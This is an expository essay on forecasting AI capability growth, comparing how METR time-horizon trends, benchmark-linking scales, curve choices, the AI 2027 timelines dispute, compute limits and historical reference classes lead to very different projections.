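| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
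| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, attributes the 12-hour figure for February 2026 to Claude Opus 4.6.

The random walk uses only the first and last models in the window, so its estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting model. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 151 days on average. Starting eight months later, with the November version of GPT-4, cuts the doubling time by almost a quarter, to 116 days, even though that version was hardly better than the first.

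The error formula also needs a value for σ. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reproduces METR's earlier estimates, which cover more models from 2024. In those estimates, the best horizon at the end of each May and November from May 2023 to November 2025 was 5.4, 8.6, 8.6, 30, 91 and 289 minutes. The five half-yearly changes were 0.7, 0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.7 doublings, with an average of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.78.

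Suppose a forecaster uses these numbers to project from 12 hours in February 2026 to February 2028, four half-years ahead:

- central forecast = 12 × 2^(4 × 1.15) ≈ 290 hours
- typical error = 0.78 × √(4 + 16/5) ≈ 2.1 doublings

A typical error of 2.1 doublings is a factor of 4.3 in either direction, so the range is about 70 to 1,250 hours. If the squared errors are twice as large as the formula predicts, as they were for technology costs, the range widens to 37 to 2,300 hours.

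Five changes are very few for estimating σ, so even this range is rough. METR's figures are also less exact than listed prices. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than twice the central estimate. A random walk starts from a single measurement, so any error in that measurement carries into every later forecast. A regression line is less affected because it averages over many models, which is a good reason to fit one to time horizons even though the random walk did better on costs.

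### How the fitting window decides the result

METR fits regression lines and reports a doubling time for each of three periods. The table below projects each doubling time forward from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(730 / doubling time in days).

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | In 40-hour weeks |
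|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 times | 158 hours | 4 weeks |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 times | 574 hours | 14 weeks |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 302 times | 3,630 hours | 91 weeks |

All three forecasters start from the same model and use the same method, but one expects AI systems to manage a month of skilled work at even odds, and another expects almost two years' worth.

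The choice of window matters more than the statistical uncertainty within a window. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which corresponds to 23- to 113-fold growth over two years. The forecasts from the long and short windows both fall outside that range. The starting value matters less than either the window or the uncertainty within it. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours instead of 12, every forecast would reach a given level one doubling time later, a delay of three to seven months.

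A forecaster who fits the data since 2019 assumes that whatever drove progress over the whole period still determines its pace, and that the recent burst is luck or a one-off gain. One who starts in 2024 assumes that whatever sped up progress around then will last for the whole forecast. A 2023 start falls between the two, but if the pace changed early in 2024, the resulting 131-day figure averages a slow period and a fast one and may describe neither.

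*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in reasoning training to slow for much the same reason.

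That argument depends on whether reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, which is uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, notes that the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, its first model with built-in step-by-step reasoning, until September, and several models without that ability fit the faster trend.

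Farmer and Lafond's results favour the longest window, but only for a process whose average rate doesn't change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, which weakens the case for starting in 2019. That evidence doesn't make the shortest window the obvious replacement, because the shortest window's estimate rests on about two years of data and METR's table gives no interval for it. A forecaster who has to publish one number can reasonably use the window since 2023 if they report the other two results beside it.

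Newer data have barely changed the doubling times estimated over longer periods. Dror Poleg, who replots METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days for the period since 2023, with models up to April 2026. At those rates, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 177 and 606 hours, respectively, after two years. By contrast, METR's January revision of its tasks had by itself cut the doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

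The choice of window also affects the earlier projection of about 180 hours in February 2027. That projection used a doubling time of about 93 days, close to METR's figure for the shortest window. With the full-series doubling time, the horizon would reach only about 43 hours by then.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The time horizon mostly covers software work. Other benchmarks cover more subjects, but their scores have a floor and a ceiling, so no single test shows a long trend.

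Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined the tests together. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their scores on B link all three. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that level scores 73% and a model three units above it scores 95%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

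The formula doesn't include dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily. The capability of the best models still rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To make that number meaningful, Ho and colleagues matched their scale to METR's estimates:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

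A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. (The main text gives five months, but a footnote with the calculation gives four.) Ho and colleagues convert their 2028 forecast into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The result is sensitive to small differences in capability, because every extra 0.1 units multiplies the horizon by 1.45. Putting exactly 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 11 weeks counted around the clock.

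Extrapolating METR's doubling time since 2023 gives a similar forecast, about 2,100 hours in October 2028. The agreement adds only a little confidence, because the conversion formula comes from METR's own data and both forecasts assume that recent growth continues.

Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and note that it ignores what drives the trend. They say it could fail if growth in computing power slows or if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. A version of the forecast made in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

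They also estimated how much of the trend comes from better algorithms. They compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with a single recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with training compute alone, and attributed the rest of the progress to algorithms. On their central estimate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stopped growing. At that rate, the time horizon would double about every seven and a half months instead of every four. A forecast that uses the full rate of 0.55 units a year therefore assumes that developers will keep increasing training compute.

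A single score also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The choice of tests affects the score more arbitrarily, since splitting a benchmark into two halves doubles its weight even though no model's answers have changed.

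### The current rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so one unit equals about 24 index points. The Rosetta Stone rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore roughly 13 points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. This conversion is approximate because the index now includes newer models and more results.

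In its latest analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes about 17 months.

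Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which ended in December 2025, gave a slightly higher rate of 15.5 points a year from April 2024, up from 8.3 before then. The drop from 15.5 to 14 is not good evidence of a slowdown, because 14 is within the earlier estimate's 90% interval of 13 to 18 and the two analyses used different methods. The earlier one split the models by date and fitted two lines that had to meet, while the later one split them by type and fitted the lines separately.

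If the current trend continues, the best score should be about 167 in early October 2026 and 170 at the start of 2027. For the next record-setting model, Epoch AI gives 90% prediction intervals of 163 to 172 at the first date and 166 to 176 at the second. It calculated these intervals by refitting the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adding the usual scatter of models around the line.

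These intervals widen slowly because the regression treats each departure from the line as temporary. In a random walk, the shocks would accumulate and the intervals would widen faster. The difference is small for a forecast a few months ahead, but extending the same line to 2030 would rely heavily on the assumption that the index returns to the line after every departure.

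## Choosing between curves that fit the same past

Forecasters can extend a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the time horizon could also level off or double faster and faster. The three curves can look much the same for several years, so two forecasters who fit different curves to the same data can end up with very different baselines.

### Three curves and the reasons for each

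An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If h₀ is today's horizon and T is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

We would expect this curve if developers keep multiplying their inputs at a steady rate and each doubling of inputs keeps lengthening the horizon by the same factor. The first condition has held so far. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. The second condition is a pattern in past data that theory only partly explains.

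An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, L:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The curve is steepest at its inflection point, t₀, where it reaches half of its ceiling, L. Its proportional growth rate is k(1 − h/L), so at a tenth of the ceiling that rate is still 90% of its original value. An S-curve suits a technology with limited potential, or one whose growth uses up something scarce.

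A superexponential curve is any curve that grows faster than an exponential. In the version that the OECD and the AI Futures Project both use, each doubling takes a fixed fraction, r, of the time the last one took:

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − (1 − r)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln r)

This could happen if AI systems speed up the research that improves them, or if very long tasks need few skills beyond those that moderately long tasks require.

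In the invented example below, all three curves pass through 12 hours today and are growing at a rate that would double the horizon in four months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 120 hours, and the superexponential has an r of 0.9.

| Curve | A year ago | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1.3 hours | 12 hours | 63 hours | 110 hours |
| Exponential | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 96 hours | 768 hours |
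| Superexponential | 2.1 hours | 12 hours | 125 hours | about 5,000 hours |

The curves' values for a year ago differ by a factor of 1.6 at most. METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, spans a factor of more than four, so forecasters could hardly use measurements from that year to choose between the curves. Two years from now, the highest value is 45 times the lowest.

### An S-curve made of two technologies

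METR considered an S-curve when it first published its trend, and reported that the inflection point lay far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

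Ge and colleagues' result depends on how they measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% adds as much error as predicting 22 minutes for a model whose true horizon is 2 minutes. The curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models and hardly at all on the early years of steady doubling.

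Later data count heavily against this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this curve places in June 2025. METR's revised time-horizon estimates for models released on either side of that month are 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, so the ceiling would be between about four and seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the same month the paper appeared.

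The paper's second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. Ge and colleagues suppose that a model's horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the terms because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. In their account, base models improved exponentially until the cost of making them larger became prohibitive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going.

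They fitted this model to METR's results on individual tasks. The base curve's inflection point was 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the reasoning curve's was 6 June 2026. They also tried replacing both S-curves with exponentials or with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces. The mean squared error was 204 with S-curves, 512 with splines and 2,875 with exponentials. It was 340 for METR's ordinary exponential and 27 for the single S-curve.

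Ge and colleagues also proved that several S-curves can together look like one exponential. They considered a product of k identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows at a falling proportional rate between the first and the last, and then levels off. A forecaster looking only at the product could extend the trend straight past the last inflection point. But in this simplified version the proportional growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's trend got steeper in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that steepening only because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

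Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's exponential. They also acknowledge that the errors are not fairly comparable, because they fitted the curves to minimise different things. They set out to show that a plateau was plausible and did not offer a rigorous forecast.

Their two-part model and METR's long-run exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, so earlier measurements could not show which was more accurate. Both were probably too low by February 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 gives only about six and a half hours six months later. The two projections should have begun to diverge in the summer of 2026, but METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. The host of AXRP, who worked at METR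 when he recorded the episode with Lifland, described the time horizon as close to saturated.

### What happens when each doubling comes faster

The OECD's "accelerates" class uses the superexponential formula with r set to 0.9, a 10% speed-up per doubling. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The first n doublings together take:

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

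As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With the OECD's starting value of seven months, the curve reaches infinity after 70 months, which is June 2031 if the count starts in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

The OECD paper doesn't show this because it stops extrapolating at a task length of one month, where Hobbs and colleagues assume that the time horizon stops being a useful measure. The curve passes that length in early 2029. It reaches about 28 years, counted around the clock, by June 2030 and 50 years a month later. "More than a month" in the OECD's table therefore covers everything from just over a month to decades, and near the end of the curve a small error in the starting date changes the result severalfold.

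Taken literally, an infinite horizon means that an AI system succeeds at the stated rate on every task a person could do, however long the task, not that the system is infinitely intelligent. The June 2031 date follows from the assumption that the 10% speed-up never stops, so the arithmetic is no evidence that such a system will exist then. The fortieth doubling would take about three and a half days, far less than developers need to train and test a new model, so the formula can at best approximate the first several doublings.

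The time until the curve reaches infinity is T divided by the percentage speed-up, so the date depends heavily on a number nobody has measured. A speed-up of 30% gives 23 months, or July 2027, while 3% gives 233 months, or early 2045.

The "slows" class uses the same formula with r set to 1.3. The horizon then grows roughly as the 2.6th power of time. Unlike an S-curve, which also describes a slowdown, this class has no ceiling.

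### The dispute over *AI 2027*'s timelines model

*AI 2027* came with a numerical model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task their best engineers could do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecast date was when the horizon passed a threshold, which Lifland set at 10 years and his co-forecaster at 1.5 months. The team gave 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth.

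In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized these choices in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. With the model's inputs, the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the forecast still peaked in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035. Since the most likely date barely changed even for an AI that can do almost nothing, that date seems to come from something other than the AI's ability.

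Titotal also objected to the fit, because two superexponential curves with three parameters each matched METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other, in which growth sped up only gradually, reached a few months. Titotal then presented six curves without endorsing any of them. Someone could defend each one with a plausible story about which data to trust.

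| Story | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster, from the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, co-forecaster's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Faster exponential of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
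| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The dates in the first two rows now look far too early, since METR's time horizon for February 2026 was 12 hours even at the easier 50% success rate. The other four still range from next year to never.

The S-curve in the last row needs a ceiling, but data from before the inflection point reveal very little about it, so the forecaster has to guess. In its second method, the *AI 2027* team assumed a maximum score of 2.0 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and found that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates. But the team was forecasting when scores would reach 1.5, which a curve with any of these ceilings would eventually do and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 never would. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve had almost reached it already.

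The AI Futures Project replied about half a year later in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It accepted that its code had an error in how it modeled AI speeding up research, and paid titotal $500. Fixing that error alone made the median date nine months later. With further corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

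However, the team thought it should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%. Its main argument comes from METR's original paper. If an AI can eventually succeed at least 80% of the time on every task people can do, its 80% time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Titotal found this unconvincing and pointed out that the original write-up had declined to rely on it. The objection was that if an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, so the horizon will be finite. The AI Futures Project replied that the success rate could keep falling but level off above 80%, or could rise with task length, because an AI with more time and computing power can recover from bad luck. It considered both possibilities more likely than a finite horizon.

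The team also argued that long tasks reuse the same skills, such as making plans and noticing mistakes. An AI that can handle a 1,000-year task needs to learn little more to handle a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require learning many separate things. Titotal suspected the opposite for current systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

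The argument from infinity is sound if such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress. But it assumes that the AI will arrive, so it can't also show that this will happen soon. The horizon could double steadily for another decade and bend upwards only near the end. The team considers such a late bend less likely than a gradual one, but METR's data don't yet test that judgement.

The theory's claim that AI systems are becoming relatively better at long tasks is easier to check. If it is true, newer systems' success rates should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. Lifland told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet.

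The team also answered the nanosecond example. It ties the doubling time to what an AI can do, so a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, which moves the whole curve to a later date. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it doesn't establish how large the speed-up should be. Lifland estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 93% as much progress as the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 70%. The team chose a median of 92% for its next model. If the inputs to AI grow steadily and the horizon now doubles every six months, the horizon becomes infinite after 75 months at 92% and after only 20 months at 70%.

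By August 2026, Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at about 90%, though he still said its shape was very hard to set. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside commentary, traces much of the disagreement to how closely each side thinks a model must match past data. Titotal wanted a close match before anyone relied on the model. The AI 2027 team gave past data some weight, but less than it gave its arguments about how AI will develop.

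### Penalising parameters and holding back data

A curve with more parameters can bend to fit accidents in the data, so statisticians often penalise each extra one. A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. For n data points and p parameters, and assuming normally distributed errors, a lower value of this score is better:

n × ln(mean squared error) + p × ln(n)

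With 15 models, an extra parameter improves the score only if it cuts the mean squared error by more than about a sixth. Applying the formula to the errors that Ge and colleagues report gives about 58 for the single S-curve, 93 for METR's exponential and 96 for the two-part model, counting the six parameters that shape its curves. The penalty for extra parameters leaves the two-part model with a slightly worse score than the exponential.

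The single S-curve has the best score by a wide margin, although later data contradicted it most clearly. The formula's penalty adjusts for the number of parameters but not for the scale on which errors are measured, and errors in minutes favour whichever curve comes closest to the last few models. METR's exponential was also at a disadvantage because METR had fitted it to logarithms.

A forecaster can instead hold back the most recent data, fit each curve to the rest and see which one best predicts the data held back. This is called a backtest, and it exposes curves that fit past data closely but predict new data poorly. It works only once the curves' predictions differ by more than the measurement error. In the invented example above, the three curves are still within a factor of two of each other after a year, so one new model would probably not show which curve is best. An S-curve that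 has already passed its inflection point is easier to reject, because it predicts so little further improvement.

### Looking for a break

Growth may also switch from one steady rate to another. Ho and colleagues looked for such a break by fitting two joined straight lines to the capability scores of the best models, using a computer to find where the lines should meet. The fit put the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold change they had set as the threshold for a detection.

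Ho and colleagues had already tested the method on artificial data. When they built in a doubling of the growth rate, the method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also found an acceleration in 38% of the datasets that had none, and this false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. At a 38% false alarm rate, a detection would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only about 2.6, even if the method never missed one. Someone who had put the probability of an acceleration at 20% would raise it to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

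METR's time horizon sped up at around the same time. Together, the two results make a real change more likely than either would alone, although the measures draw on some of the same AI models. A break in April 2024 would also be too early for the two-part model to explain by reasoning training alone.

Even a well-established break in the trend would not determine what happens next. Two straight lines and a gently bending superexponential can fit the same few years equally well. The lines imply that the new pace will continue, while the superexponential implies that it will keep rising. A one-off gain that is about to run out would also look the same over those years.

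### Slower growth in computing power

Many curves fit the past data, so the choice between them depends largely on what is driving progress and whether it can continue. Computing power is the easiest input to examine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, hardware delivers about 30% more performance per dollar each year, much less than the fourfold yearly growth in training compute. Developers have made up the difference by spending more, and the cost of compute for a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, the compute for a leading model would cost about 60 times as much in 2030 as in 2026.

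Estimates cited in the OECD paper suggest that growth at the current pace is technically possible until about 2030, when electricity would begin to limit it. A single training run might then need around 6 gigawatts, compared with roughly 20 for all data centres in the United States when the estimate was made. Investors could also stop funding this growth before then. Lifland expects growth in spending and chip production to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then.

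The estimates by Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this would matter. In their model, capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year. If compute grows fourfold each year, it contributes 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units, for a total of 0.53 units a year, which doubles the time horizon about every four months.

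Now suppose spending stays flat, so compute grows by only 30% a year. Its contribution falls to 0.04 units. If algorithms keep improving as before, the total is 0.34 units and the horizon doubles about every six and a half months. But developers need compute to find and test better algorithms. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the total falls to 0.10 units and each doubling takes about 22 months.

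The two answers differ so much that the link between compute and algorithms matters more than the exact date of a slowdown. Evidence on that link is mixed. Hobbs and colleagues cite one analysis in which the most important recent algorithms helped small systems little or not at all but brought large gains in big ones, which suggests that progress depends on scale. Another analysis they cite found that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

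### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research could instead make AI progress accelerate. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability multiplies the speed of research by g, and that the next doubling needs f times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes f/g times as long as the one before. If research speed doubles whenever ability does, g is 2. An f of 1.8 then gives the OECD's accelerating curve, 2 gives an exponential, and 2.6 gives the OECD's slowing curve. AI can therefore speed up research without making progress accelerate.

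The case for acceleration is that g could become large once AI systems do most of the work, because a company can run many copies of a system at high speed. Lifland told AXRP that his team's estimates of this loop made a very fast takeoff look plausible, though he was very uncertain about them.

The case against it is that the easiest improvements tend to come first, which raises f, and that research also needs experiments, which use scarce computing power and keep g down. The original *AI 2027* model accounted for the limit on computing power by averaging the speed of algorithmic research with a compute speed that AI could not change. An AI that made algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, would make overall progress only 4.75 times as fast.

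It is hard to estimate g from past data, because AI contributed little to research until recently. Lifland's co-forecaster guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. But titotal showed that the original model implied AI had made overall progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. The AI Futures Project attributed the mismatch to the error in its code and reported a much better match after fixing it.

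The project's later model plots the time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time. Slower investment delays the date at which each point on the curve is reached, and automated research brings it forward, but neither changes the curve's shape. Readers can therefore accept the curve and still disagree about the dates. A forecaster who projects a constant doubling time in calendar time into the 2030s has to assume either that compute keeps growing at its recent pace or that faster research almost exactly makes up for the shortfall.

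## Letting the history of technology set the starting assumption

When several curves fit the recent data about equally well, forecasters can look outside AI for a starting point. They collect similar earlier cases, called a *reference class*, count how those cases turned out, and use the result as the default until they have evidence that AI is different. This method can produce a probability. People also use history more loosely to argue that anyone who expects AI to be an exception has to prove it, which may be fair but doesn't give planners a probability.

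### Choosing a class, counting outcomes and adjusting

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe how Kahneman and several colleagues expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years. One of the colleagues, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years.

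The expert had chosen a class (teams writing a new curriculum) and counted its outcomes. The remaining step is to adjust for what is special about the case. In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a formula for this:

adjusted estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between such estimates and the eventual outcomes. If the class average is 8.5 years, the forecaster's own estimate is 2 years and r is 0.3, the adjusted estimate is about 6.6 years. If the estimates have no predictive value, r is zero and the forecaster should use the class average.

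AGI has no earlier cases, and nobody can measure r for it. Forecasters therefore have to use a broader reference class, and the default depends heavily on which one they pick.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones faster. A forecaster who treats AI as a general-purpose technology will expect decades to pass between an invention and its full effects.

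In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a leading contest in 2012, although it had only two earlier years for comparison. These two cases from AI research suggest steady progress, but a list that included the board game Go or protein folding might not.

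In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided the history of world output into periods of faster and faster growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. If another transition sped up growth by as much as one of the last two, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But this projection relies on only two past transitions, and a forecaster who uses only data since 1950 will find none and expect growth of a few per cent a year.

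A single reference class can support different starting assumptions. Hanson's growth rates make a dramatic change look possible. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson argued in 2008 that AI would arrive gradually, as farming and industry had, with inventions building on one another over decades.

### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) used several weak reference classes to estimate the probability of AGI. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if all they had known since 1956 was how much effort was going into AI research and that it had not yet produced AGI.

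He started with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. If each year of research counts as one trial and the first n years have failed, the next year has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project.

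Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is:

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number of "virtual successes", v, determines how quickly failures change the forecaster's initial estimate, with a higher v making the change slower. Davidson preferred a v of 1, which gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first N − 1 years of research.

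His central estimate for the first-year chance was 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which equals 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%.

The number depends mainly on N, which Davidson took from four reference classes. The last column below gives the formula's result for each estimate or limit, starting from 2020.

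| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% |

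Davidson considered the conjectures the least relevant, although they have the best data. He thought the first class was the most relevant, but he based it on 11 successful projects, with a median completion time of 75 years, and had to allow for the failed projects that such a list leaves out. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

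He also tried measuring trials by researchers' working time or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so the years after 2020 contain many more trials, and his central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% using researchers' time and 15% using computing power. He then combined the approaches, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got an overall estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

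A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", so the probability assigned to it is meaningless. Davidson's defence is that the trials need not be real, because what matters is how they spread probability over arrival dates. This answers the objection to the model's form, but a forecaster still has to justify a median arrival time of 299 years from the start of research.

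The method supports a probability, but it is uncertain and leaves out most of what people know about AI. Suppose AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2026. With N at 300, the chance for the next year is then 1/370, and the chance by 2036 has fallen to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain. The calculation would be the same if AI systems had not improved at all since 2020. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and a forecast made six years later has to depend mostly on that evidence.

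His framework is more useful against the common argument that past failure to build AGI makes it very unlikely soon. If the annual chance started at 1/300 in 1956, 64 years of failure lowered it only to 1/364. Past failure alone therefore couldn't justify giving AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036. A sceptic also had to think that AGI would have looked centuries away in 1956.

### How often technologies jumped ahead of trend

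Forecasters can also use history to estimate how much probability to give a sudden break in a trend. AI Impacts measured the size of past jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. At the previous rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

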